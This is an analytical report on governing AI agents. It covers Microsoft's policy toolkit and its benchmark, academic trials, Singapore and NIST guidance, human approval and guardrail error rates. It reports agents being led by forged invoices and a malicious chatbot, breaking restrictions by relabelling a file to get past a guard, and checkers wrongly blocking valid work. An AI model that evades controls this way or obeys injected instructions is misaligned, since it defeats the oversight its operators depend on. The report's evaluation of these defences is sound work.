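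*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists similar designs from the security companies Wallarm and Cisco. It also cites a joint advisory in which the American agencies CISA and NSA and allied cybersecurity agencies recommend checking policy at every call, not just when the agent starts.

The paper agrees with Microsoft about where to enforce rules, but argues that the languages for writing them are too limited and should express obligations and exemptions as well as permissions and prohibitions. For instance, the invoice company may want its agent to telephone a supplier's known number after receiving new bank details. An engine that only allows or denies proposed actions cannot make the agent propose the call.

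A fixed rule is also quick to verify. Heil suggests spending 45 minutes installing the toolkit, writing one policy, blocking one dangerous action and showing the result to the company's head of security. For a fixed rule, that test is more useful to the company than Microsoft's benchmark because it uses the company's own agent and tools. The toolkit's code is public, its licence is permissive and its core works without Microsoft's cloud, so outsiders can inspect it and report faults.

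Microsoft has also been fairly open about what it has released. It told developers in April that the toolkit was a public preview and might change. In its otherwise enthusiastic launch post, it also warns that no security layer is a complete solution.

### Limits that Microsoft lists

On its limitations page, Microsoft discloses more than most vendors do. The first gap it lists is that the engine can approve actions that are harmless separately but harmful together. If the rules let an agent read a database and post messages to Slack, the agent can post the customer list in a public channel, because the engine will approve both steps. The invoice company would face the same problem if it let its agent update suppliers' bank details and pay any account on file. A forged letter could lead the agent to change a supplier's bank details and then pay the new account, and the rules would permit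 both actions. Microsoft plans rules that evaluate whole sequences of actions, but they were not yet available in April.

The page also explains that the log records attempts and decisions but does not verify what happened afterwards. An entry can read "action allowed, executed" even if the agent never achieved its goal. Microsoft's post for developers gives a different impression by listing "execution outcome" among the things the log records. An auditor checking whether a payment reached the right supplier will still need a separate record, such as a bank statement.

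The default setting is the toolkit's most awkward limit for newcomers. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, it allows every action, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". Without rules, it would have allowed all 45 of the benchmark's prohibited requests. For real use, Microsoft recommends a strict mode, which denies anything that a rule doesn't explicitly allow. The company was also working on a warning for missing rules.

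The permissive default probably makes the toolkit easier to try, since an agent keeps working while its developer learns to write policies. Siddique writes in the launch post that people tend not to adopt optional security, but the toolkit's control is still partly optional because it does nothing until someone writes its rules.

Some of the toolkit's gaps are easier to overlook. An agent may keep an email credential after finishing the task that required it, so an attacker who later takes over the agent also gets access to the email. The toolkit's versions for different programming languages also identify agents in two different formats, so a rule that names agents in one format won't match agents in the other.

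Microsoft credits outsiders with several of these findings, including the security firm Periculo with the one about missing rules. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit* notes that independent testers have published ways around the enforcement layer. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a rival design, argues that software cannot guarantee enforcement if it shares a process with the agent, but calls Microsoft's toolkit the most comprehensive industry effort of its kind.

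### How the 0% figure spread

The figure was already used for promotion before the toolkit existed. Siddique's article presents the test under the heading "0% Violation Rate" as proof that the architecture works. The package page for Agent Control Plane puts 0% and 26.67% in a banner near the top, with the 45 malicious prompts much further down.

Microsoft's post for developers is more restrained. It reports the 60 prompts and the 26.67% violation rate for prompts alone, but doesn't give a rate for the toolkit. Other writers do. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, a vendor's blog post, credits Microsoft's .NET team with "the cleanest benchmark in agent security this month" and reports a 0% violation rate for the toolkit in the same scenarios. It concludes that the number "should end the argument" over whether deterministic policy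 is worth the engineering cost, but doesn't say how many prompts produced it.

Nothing in that passage indicates that the 0% came from 45 fixed prompts or that the baseline was a simulation. PolicyLayer may well be right that a model should not be its own policy engine, but the benchmark adds very little evidence for that.

maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure* took both percentages from the toolkit's front page on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The blog calls the comparison "a bold claim", but regards exact reproduction as less important than the architecture. That is reasonable for a reader who only wants to understand the design. A buyer comparing two products that both enforce rules in code would need the reproduction, since the architecture can't tell them apart.

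The language on the front page later became stronger. The copy in Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit* describes actions that the toolkit denies as "structurally impossible". Strictly speaking, this covers only actions that pass through the engine and that a rule forbids, but a hurried manager could easily take it to cover every harmful action.

### Versions and adoption

Microsoft has released new versions quickly. The package page for version 2.3.0, *Agent Governance*, described it as a community preview "for testing and evaluation only" and not an official signed release. By version 3.7.0, released on 18 May, Microsoft was signing the packages and calling them production-quality, but still warning of breaking changes. PyPI (2026), the main public index of Python software, dates version 4.0.0 of the toolkit's command-line package to 30 May. According to Rubinlake, that version merged 45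 Python packages into five and broke compatibility with earlier versions. On 20 October, Heil still described the toolkit as a preview.

Download and star counts suggest considerable interest in the toolkit. DepScope, a service that tracks software packages, recorded 12,488 weekly downloads in early May. jc-aiwiki's *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* recorded 2,941 stars on 27 May on GitHub, where users can star projects they like. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, and starring a project takes one click, so neither number measures how many companies run the toolkit with rules loaded.

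Integrations may matter more, because they introduce the toolkit to developers who weren't looking for it. At launch, Microsoft listed integrations with several popular systems for building agents, including Dify, which has a plugin for the toolkit in its marketplace. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes another integration, which blocks or redirects tool calls according to the toolkit's rules.

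Microsoft also promotes the toolkit alongside its other products. Siddique's *Governance at the Speed of Agents* recommends it to customers who use Microsoft's Agent Framework in production. In August, Microsoft's *MCP safety & evaluation with the Agent 365 CLI* (2026) paired the toolkit with a command-line tool for Agent 365, the company's paid service for managing agents. Enterprise DNA reported that Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month and recommended the free toolkit partly because companies can audit it for compliance.

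Microsoft said at launch that it hoped to hand the project to a foundation, so that no single vendor would control it. Rubinlake later found that one maintainer still dominated the contributions and that 265 issues were open. It advised companies whose agents hold real credentials to try the toolkit for a limited time on one non-critical agent.

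## Research frameworks and one that was measured

Microsoft at least published a benchmark with its toolkit, whereas researchers often publish governance frameworks with no measurements. Most of them acknowledge this.

### Two frameworks without results

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes AgentBound, a layer that decides whether an agent should take an action it already has permission to take. AgentBound checks the agent's permissions, a "constitution" of rules signed by the agent's owner, and a contract describing what the action does on the target site, including whether anyone can reverse it. It applies the strictest verdict. If the invoice agent may pay up to €10,000 but its owner wants a review of every new supplier, AgentBound holds a €2,000 payment to a new supplier until a person reviews it. AgentBound then signs a receipt recording which version of each rule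 applied, so an auditor can rerun the decision.

The paper also defines a benchmark. Each scenario has a correct verdict fixed in advance, and the main safety measure is the escape rate, the share of rule-breaking actions that get through. The plan is to run every scenario with permissions alone and then add the other two authorities, which would show what each contributes. The results and code are due later.

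Even then, the benchmark will mostly show whether AgentBound applies its rules correctly, because it excludes the language model by design. Like Microsoft's software tests, it can't show that an owner forgot to write a rule.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) addresses the problem that harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence, which Microsoft lists first among its toolkit's limits. In the paper's framework, each policy takes as input the agent's identity, its steps so far, the action it proposes and what other agents in the organisation have done, and returns a probability that the action would be a violation. The framework combines these probabilities as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, so three policies that each return 0.2 give a combined risk of about 49%.

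That arithmetic works only if the scores are real probabilities and the risks are independent. Kaptein and colleagues say that their contribution is conceptual and that they present no experimental results. They describe a product from Kyvvu, a company two of them are affiliated with. The product's scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet calibrated against actual violations, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of a violation.

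Papers like these are still useful. Kaptein and colleagues explain why a rule about single actions will miss some data leaks. They also sensibly recommend letting a new policy flag actions without blocking them, comparing the flags with a sample of real runs, and only then switching on enforcement. Other projects could adopt AgentBound's escape rate as a measure.

Several other papers do not yet report measurements. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents under permission rules, lists the lack of any quantitative evaluation among its limitations. *EEFA* (2026) specifies how to test three agents against its ethical framework but leaves the testing to future work.

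Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents and listed each one's method. Nearly all were conceptual, legal or technical proposals. Only one was labelled "empirical", and it was a qualitative study of practitioners' views. The technical proposals may include small tests that the labels don't show, and the review stops at 2025 and leaves out preprints, where much of this work first appears. In medicine, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) also describes empirical implementations of governance as rare, although an earlier review found 35 frameworks.

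### Johnson and Naimi's experiment

Michael Johnson and Linda Naimi of Purdue University tested their own framework. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, they combined 321 sources into a specification for a product organisation staffed by AI agents. They then condensed its central routine into a procedure of about 5,200 characters, put it before each task, and compared agents with and without it.

The tasks came from CHI-Bench, a set of 75 simulated jobs in healthcare administration, with 25 in each of three domains. In prior authorisation, the agent asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. In utilisation management, it works for the insurer and reviews whether care is justified. In care management, it coordinates a patient's continuing care. The agent has 87 tools across 20 simulated apps and a handbook of 1,290 documents.

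After each run, a grader compares the state of the simulated systems with a list of weighted checks. The agent receives a partial score from 0 to 1 and passes only if it satisfies every required check. Johnson and Naimi kept the model, tools, handbook and grader the same in both conditions, so any difference on a task should come from the procedure or from chance.

| Model | Domain | Passes without the procedure | Passes with it |
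|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | Prior authorisation and utilisation management | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prior authorisation | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Utilisation management | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Kimi 2.7-code | Prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Prior authorisation | 5 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
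| GPT-5.6-sol | Prior authorisation | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Utilisation management | 5 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Care management | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

The framework did not reliably help weaker models. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average partial score over 73 tasks rose from 0.330 to 0.333. On Qwen3.6, the whole framework did worse than a one-sentence instruction to reread everything the agent wrote to the system and confirm that the change had been saved. With that instruction, the agent passed 4 of 20 tasks. Agents had often made changes and moved on without checking them.

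Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure uses up limited capacity that a weaker model needs for the task. A version cut to about 1,200 characters recovered most of the lost score, which fits that explanation. But they didn't vary capacity directly, and the rise from 2 passes to 4 could easily be luck. Their paired test gives a p-value of about 0.75, which means chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four if the sentence made no difference.

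### How strong the frontier result is

On Opus 4.8, success at prior authorisation rose from 24% without the procedure (95% confidence interval 12% to 43%) to 40% with it (23% to 59%). A true rate of 30% in both conditions would fit these data.

Because the agent attempted the same tasks twice, looking at the tasks whose result changed is a better test than checking whether the intervals overlap. The net gain was four passes, so in the most favourable case four tasks changed from fail to pass and none changed from pass to fail. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction with probability 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5%. Any change from pass to fail would make the evidence weaker.

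The replications provide stronger evidence. A second run on a frontier model showed the same gain of 16 percentage points, although its absolute scores were lower. Gemini and Kimi each gained five passes and lost none, which has a probability of about 6% for each model under the same coin-flip assumption. These results suggest that the procedure helps some strong models with these 25 tasks. They are weaker evidence about other tasks, since every model attempted the same ones. A trial with separate groups would need about 130 tasks in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 24% to 40%, or fewer if it paired them.

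The gains also didn't carry over to other work. Gemini's average partial score in utilisation management fell by 0.248 with the procedure. In care management, the procedure raised Opus's passes from 2 of 6 to 4 of 6 in an early trial, but larger trials on two other models found no such benefit. Johnson and Naimi now attribute the early result to the small sample.

Johnson and Naimi traced one failure partly to their own wording. In some prior-authorisation cases, a tool recommended submitting the request even though the file contained a reason not to. One frontier model always overrode the tool and another always deferred to it. The procedure had told agents to "drive the case to its correct terminal status", which seems to have encouraged submission. Johnson and Naimi rewrote that paragraph of the procedure so that refusing, escalating and gathering more information counted as equally complete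 outcomes, and the score on the hardest task went from 0 to 1. An invoice company that told its agent to "clear every invoice" could create the same problem.

They also gave Opus a checklist for each case, based on the case's own policy and published standards. It then passed 17 of 25 prior-authorisation tasks on single attempts, or 21 when a selection step could choose among five attempts. Because they had refined the checklists by studying failures on the same 25 tasks, they froze the system and ran it again without the case-specific facts, and it passed 12. They conclude that the general guidance works beyond the cases they tuned it on, because the interval for that result starts at 30%, above the original 24%. But the original rate could be as high as 43%, and the rerun used the same tasks.

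The pass rate treats an agent that leaves a field blank the same as one that submits a request it should have withheld, so even a larger sample would not have measured harm. The procedure also covered only 8 of the framework's 26 components fully and 4 in part. It left out the audit ledger, human approval and rules enforced in code, so the experiment tested written advice to a model more than it tested controls. Johnson and Naimi, who designed both the framework and the trial, disclose these limits and call their findings exploratory.

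### Trials that counted violations

Other 2026 trials tested individual rules and checks rather than a whole framework. Some again measured task success. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), an agent's success rate on 26 tasks rose from 46.2% with no policies to 78.2% with five, partly because it started declining questions it couldn't answer. Three trials counted violations more directly.

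In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave agents a restricted file and a choice of specialists. An outside specialist earned the agent more points than an internal one, but the restriction barred sending the file outside without approval. Each condition had 384 runs. Agents broke the restriction in 46 runs with no rule, 27 with a brief written rule and none with a detailed one.

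A guard in code that checked the file's current label let through 22 violations, all in scenarios where the agent could relabel the file first. Nobody had told the agents to look for this loophole. One DeepSeek model accounted for 18 of the violations. A guard in code that checked the file's original restriction let through none.

The detailed rule and the better guard therefore had the same score, but agents under the detailed rule never attempted a violation, while those under the guard attempted violations in 51 runs. The guard blocked every attempt, and in 44 of those runs the agent then finished the job legitimately. A company that relied on the written rule could lose its protection by changing models. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, twelve models given a purchasing rule in their instructions complied at rates from 43.5% to 89.5%. The detailed rule's perfect score also reflects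 inside knowledge, because Abdullah X had built the loophole and warned about relabelling in the rule.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested checks by a second language model in simulated airline and retail customer service. Without checks, agents made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against policy, in 60 of 540 runs. In the strictest version, the second model reviewed each proposed change, sent it back for correction up to twice, and then blocked it. This did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

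The checks sometimes blocked legitimate work. In one retail case, the checking model rejected a valid order change five times because the software passed it only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status began at character 950. Im found this by reading individual logs, since the overall rates didn't show the cause. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 models from April 2025, so newer models might do better with or without the checks.

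In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) got a much better result on the same benchmark by using fixed rules. Their software translates a written policy into rules that run without a language model. The share of changes that broke the policy fell from 234 of 353 to 3 of 116 in the airline tasks, and from 188 of 611 to 40 of 582 in retail. All three work for the company that built the software. They counted violations against a reference version of the same policy, which is much the same weakness as in Microsoft's benchmark. A looser reading of a clause about customer confirmation also lowers the airline starting rate from 66.3% to 36.8%.

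Yu and colleagues also show how a reasonable policy can become a useless control. Their software first turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. Their automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules for structural faults like this.

### An experiment that would measure harm

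The invoice company could combine the best parts of these trials by running its agent against a test bank in three conditions: alone, with a one-sentence reminder to check account numbers, and with the full governance layer. The second condition is included because one sentence might work as well as the expensive product. The invoices would include genuine bills, accidental duplicates and forgeries. People who had no part in building the layer would write the forgeries and adapt them to get past it.

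The company should record attempted wrongful payments, completed ones and their value, and how many genuine bills the agent paid on time. Without that last number, an agent that did nothing would look perfectly safe. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an evaluation in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

The results should come from the test bank's ledger. When Im asked language models to grade conversations, the smaller ones passed at least 9 of 11 forbidden changes that human reviewers had confirmed. A stronger model still passed 6. When Im also gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of 55 runs in which the agent had done everything right.

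If the agent alone paid 12% of forgeries and the company wanted to detect a fall to 6%, it would need about 350 different forgeries in each condition. Repeating a few forgeries many times wouldn't be a substitute, because an agent that falls for a forgery once will probably fall for it again.

The company could then estimate the harm prevented by multiplying the number of forgeries it receives by the fall in the failure rate and by the average loss. With 10 forgeries a month averaging €8,000 each, a fall from 12% to 6% would save about €4,800 a month, before subtracting the cost of the layer and of any genuine bills it delayed. The company would have to get the number of forgeries from its own records, because a simulation can't measure it.

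Model fees are unlikely to be the obstacle to testing. Abdullah X's 5,280 runs cost about $3 and Im's 2,160 runs cost about $93, although realistic forgeries and skilled outside testers would cost far more.

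## Government frameworks and their reliance on human approval

Johnson and Naimi's experiment left out human approval, a control that governments rely on heavily. In its guidance, Singapore asks companies to require approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the United States, NIST has asked companies how people should supervise agents but is still working on its main guidance on agent controls.

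### Singapore's framework

Singapore's IMDA published the first version of its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May. The framework has four parts. In the first, a company decides whether a task suits an agent and limits the agent's tools and data before it starts. The second covers who is responsible for the agent and when a person should approve its actions. The third covers technical controls, testing, gradual release and monitoring. Under the fourth, users should know what the agent can do and whom to contact when it fails, and they should keep enough skill to do the work without it.

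In response to companies' feedback on the first version, IMDA added material on groups of agents, managing changes to an agent, and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while. An annex of further reading includes OWASP's list and Microsoft's launch post for the Agent Governance Toolkit, which was then seven weeks old. Companies that follow the government's reading list will therefore find controls whose effect on harm nobody had measured.

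### What the case studies measure

IMDA accurately describes the framework as a collection of current best practices and real-world examples. Version 1.5 contains 15 case studies, including IMDA's own on the agent platform OpenClaw. None reports how much harm occurred with and without a control.

Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer screen as a person would. In one task, the agent filled in applications for social assistance and was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details, but it included them in "a significant number of cases". In another, the testers built a malicious chatbot, and the agent sometimes followed its instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. The case study suggests clearer prompts and a list of permitted sites, but it doesn't give the number of failures or report a second round of tests with those fixes.

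City Developments Limited, a property company, had the consultancy Knovel test whether the company's agent would leak data between departments. The test covered seven accounts and four business areas. Knovel logged in as a user with restricted access, asked increasingly indirect questions about another department, and compared the answers with those an authorised user received. This is a sensible way to test an access control, and other companies could copy it. IMDA's summary describes the method but omits the number of leaks Knovel found.

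Dayos, the automation company, scored each type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and may not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos says it will reconsider that ban for specific actions once safeguards have improved and been validated in real environments. It is right to require that evidence before giving the agent more permissions. But the case study omits how often engineers rejected the agent's proposed fix, which Dayos could probably have looked up easily.

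IMDA asks companies to gather much better evidence than its own case studies provide. It wants them to test an agent before deployment on whole workflows, not just final answers, and to repeat each test because the agent may behave differently the next time. The tests should cover whether the agent asks for approval when it is supposed to. Companies should then release the agent gradually, keep testing it, and regularly audit whether human oversight still works. Few of the frameworks covered so far include anything comparable.

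Singapore's government has also tested agents directly. In June 2026, its AI Safety Institute and South Korea's jointly published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues. They gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as preparing handover files for a new employee, without anyone attacking the agents. Each institute built its own test environment. A language model graded the agents on each task against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safe data handling. No agent was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks.

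Baek and colleagues scored correctness and safety separately, to avoid mistaking an agent that failed early for a safe one. If an agent never sent an email, for example, they didn't give it credit for keeping a password out of that email, and they tracked how often this happened. The evaluation measured agents rather than the framework's controls, but most of the work needed to measure the controls is done, since someone could run the same 12 tasks with and without an approval step.

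### What NIST has issued

NIST launched its initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists its aims as industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. NIST began by collecting opinions. Its request for information on agent security closed on 9 March with more than 500 responses, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). It also planned listening sessions from April with people in healthcare, finance and education, mainly about what was keeping them from adopting AI.

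The part most relevant to a company with an invoice agent is a planned set of control overlays. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. NIST says in its FAQ that the overlays are voluntary and that it aimed to publish a first public draft early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025.

Progress has been slower than that. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page as updated on 20 October 2026, offers a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies things and doesn't act on its own. The page still describes the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed. (A presidential order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence",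 or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", hence the page's new title.)

According to slides from May, NIST staff develop an overlay in four steps. They choose a use case, assess the risks, select and adapt controls, and look for risks that the controls don't cover. For predictive AI, they used a "notional" risk assessment, based on an illustrative system. None of the steps tests whether the chosen controls stop attacks. NIST reasons that AI systems will mostly need the same controls as other software, and that many organisations already know the catalogue. This is convincing for controls such as access rights, but less convincing for a control that depends on a person judging an agent's proposed actions, because agents can propose far more actions than a person can examine carefully.

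In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its technical controls include narrow access, a monitored gateway for network traffic and a quick way to shut an agent down. They don't include approval of individual actions, perhaps because the intended readers run long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies also tell developers to have both people and AI systems attack these controls before deploying them, and to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

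On 27 October, NIST published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post in a series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December.

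By early December, NIST had issued practices, a workshop report and a draft taxonomy, but apparently no control overlay for agents. The October practices build on existing cybersecurity guidance, and the workshop report reflects the participants' views. The taxonomy draws on a literature review, conversations with experts and research by NIST staff, some of which may have tested mitigations. In describing these documents, NIST doesn't mention any trial that compared agents with and without a recommended control.

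NIST could run such trials. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already attacks American companies' agent products with their consent, and it has helped run public competitions to break agents, according to the May slides. If the centre repeated some of those attacks with one control switched off each time, NIST would know which controls in the agent overlay were stopping them.

It would help to have those results before the overlay appears. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to get involved early because NIST's voluntary frameworks often influence procurement and regulators' expectations. Companies may therefore adopt the agent overlay quickly, regardless of the evidence for it.

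### Can people catch an agent's mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared what they require of people with research on what people can do. Green concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies describe. The policies also do some harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the human overseers.

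Green's study was a review of policies and earlier research, not a new experiment, and it predates today's agents. Some of the experiments on automation bias are much older. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. All the students could see the gauges, and some also had a computer that usually alerted them to events needing a response. When the computer failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges.

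Professionals are also susceptible to automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. This comparison doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread without a suggestion. Still, the gap is large, even though these were specialists looking at one image at a time.

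An invoice clerk's task differs from both because the clerk gets a yes-or-no question, perhaps dozens of times a day, and the right answer is nearly always yes. That probably makes it harder to stay alert than in the mammogram study, where almost a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

*Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of them may be watching the work and stepping in instead of approving each step, which isn't obviously worse.

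A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. The audit that IMDA recommends has the same problem. It would track how quickly people respond and how often they reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Suppose the invoice company's clerk reviews 400 payments a month, of which four are forged. A perfect clerk would reject only those four, a rate of 1%. A clerk who rejected four payments at random would have the same rate, but would approve all four forgeries about 96% of the time. Response times have a similar weakness, because a quick approval can come from a clerk who isn't reading or from one who knows the supplier well.

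IMDA's indicators are still worth collecting, because they take little effort to gather and a sudden change in them deserves investigation. But they can't show whether human approval works. Finding that out requires a test with forged invoices.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reported that human approval was the control that failed most consistently in a year of red-team exercises against deployed agents. The paper gave no failure rate.

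### Redesigning approval

The objection that these results count against badly designed approval, not approval itself, has some merit. A clerk who sees "Approve payment? Yes/No" forty times in an afternoon has little chance of catching a bad payment, but would have a much better chance with two requests a day, each showing that the account number differs from the one on file.

Microsoft recommends that the software split a combined action into its parts before asking for approval, and require more approval for actions that are hard to reverse. It also recommends using a fixed rule, rather than the model's judgment, to decide when to ask. The request should summarize the actual tool call instead of giving the agent's account of what it is doing. IMDA suggests short requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification from the approver for high-risk actions. It also says the system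 should refuse an action by default when no approver can be reached.

The advice isn't entirely consistent. In one of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language, and the published example is in the first person ("I'm going to create a full backup"). This makes the request easier to understand, but it looks like the kind of self-description that Microsoft would replace. Either approach could be right for a given user, but neither Microsoft's post nor the Tencent case study includes a test of whether approvers catch more bad actions with the new design.

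Researchers have tested related ideas in settings without agents. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants got an explanation with the AI's suggestion. Others had to think first, for example by making their own choice before seeing the suggestion. Making people think first reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that companies will be tempted to remove them. The results are mildly encouraging for IMDA's written justification, which also slows the approver down, and less so for Tencent's explanations.

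Another option is to ask for approval less often. To reduce the load on approvers, Singapore's GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, lets its developers run coding agents in a sandbox where some commands don't need approval. IMDA's case study has no before-and-after figures. Anthropic went further and built a classifier that decides many requests in the user's place. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It is also hard to tell whether the classifier is an improvement on asking the user, because the 93% approval rate doesn't show how many of those cases a user would have stopped.

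Even weak human approval may be worth its cost. If the invoice clerk spends a minute on each of 400 payments and costs €40 an hour, the approval step costs about €270 a month. Stopping one €8,000 forgery every two and a half years would cover that. This is a good reason to keep an approval step while better evidence is gathered, but it doesn't justify replacing the fixed check on account numbers with human review.

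A trial of a new approval screen would be fairly simple. The company would randomly assign each payment to the old screen or the new one and mix in harmless test forgeries. It would then compare the two screens on the share of forgeries that clerks stopped and the number of genuine bills they held up. To detect an increase in the share of forgeries stopped from 20% to 40%, it would need about 80 forgeries for each screen.

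The forgeries would have to be rare, because a clerk who meets one every ten minutes will be far more alert than usual. If forgeries made up 2% of the company's 400 monthly payments, it could test only eight a month, and the trial would take 20 months. A software vendor with 100 customers of that size could finish it in about a week.

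## Guardrail products

A company whose staff can't check every agent action may buy a guardrail to do some of the checking. Vendors usually advertise these products with a detection rate, which means little without a false-alarm rate. Both rates can change a lot when the product screens a different kind of text.

### How a guardrail decides

Most products use one or more of three methods. The first is a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, which gives each new text a score, usually from 0 to 1. The second is a separate language model that acts as a judge. For example, it might read the user's request and an invoice, then check whether the invoice contains instructions for the agent to do something the user didn't ask for. The third is a set of fixed rules, which Microsoft's toolkit uses.

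A classifier needs a threshold, the score above which it flags text as an attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

Moving the threshold only helps when attacks score higher than harmless text, which they sometimes don't. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gives the example of a banking tool's message, "Password updated," which a detector called PIGuard scored 1.00, the maximum. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on harmless inputs that resemble attacks. For classifiers trained specifically on injections, no threshold kept false alarms on those inputs to 10% while also reaching an F1 of 0.95. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. About a third of the wrongly blocked inputs scored above 0.9, so even a threshold of 0.9 would have blocked them.

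### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate requests. The filter raises 95 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. With 1,000 malicious requests instead of 100, the same filter would raise 950 real alarms and 990 false ones, so about half would be real. Few companies know their own rate. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) puts detections of longer malicious payloads at close to 1% of observed prompts in May. But these detections aren't confirmed attacks, and a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1% of prompts even if nobody attacked. The figure had risen roughly fivefold since March. A constant false-alarm rate can't explain that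 increase, but the increase doesn't show how many of the detections were real.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a reviewer who costs €40 an hour spends a minute on each alarm, checking all 1,094 costs about €730, or less than €8 for each attack found. That is cheap, provided the reviewer stays alert when more than nine in ten alarms are false. If the software instead blocks everything it flags, 999 legitimate requests fail.

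False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because a single task can involve many documents. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of documents and its errors are independent, an agent that reads 20 documents per task will encounter at least one false alarm in about 18% of its tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰).

### What vendors advertise

F5, which sells network and application security, advertises that its AI Guardrails product blocks 97% of attacks on language models, including 95% of prompt injections, when added to F5's web firewall. The firewall alone scored 19%. An outside laboratory, SecureIQLab, ran the tests. On another page, F5 cites 19,679 adversarial test cases, enough to make sampling error negligible.

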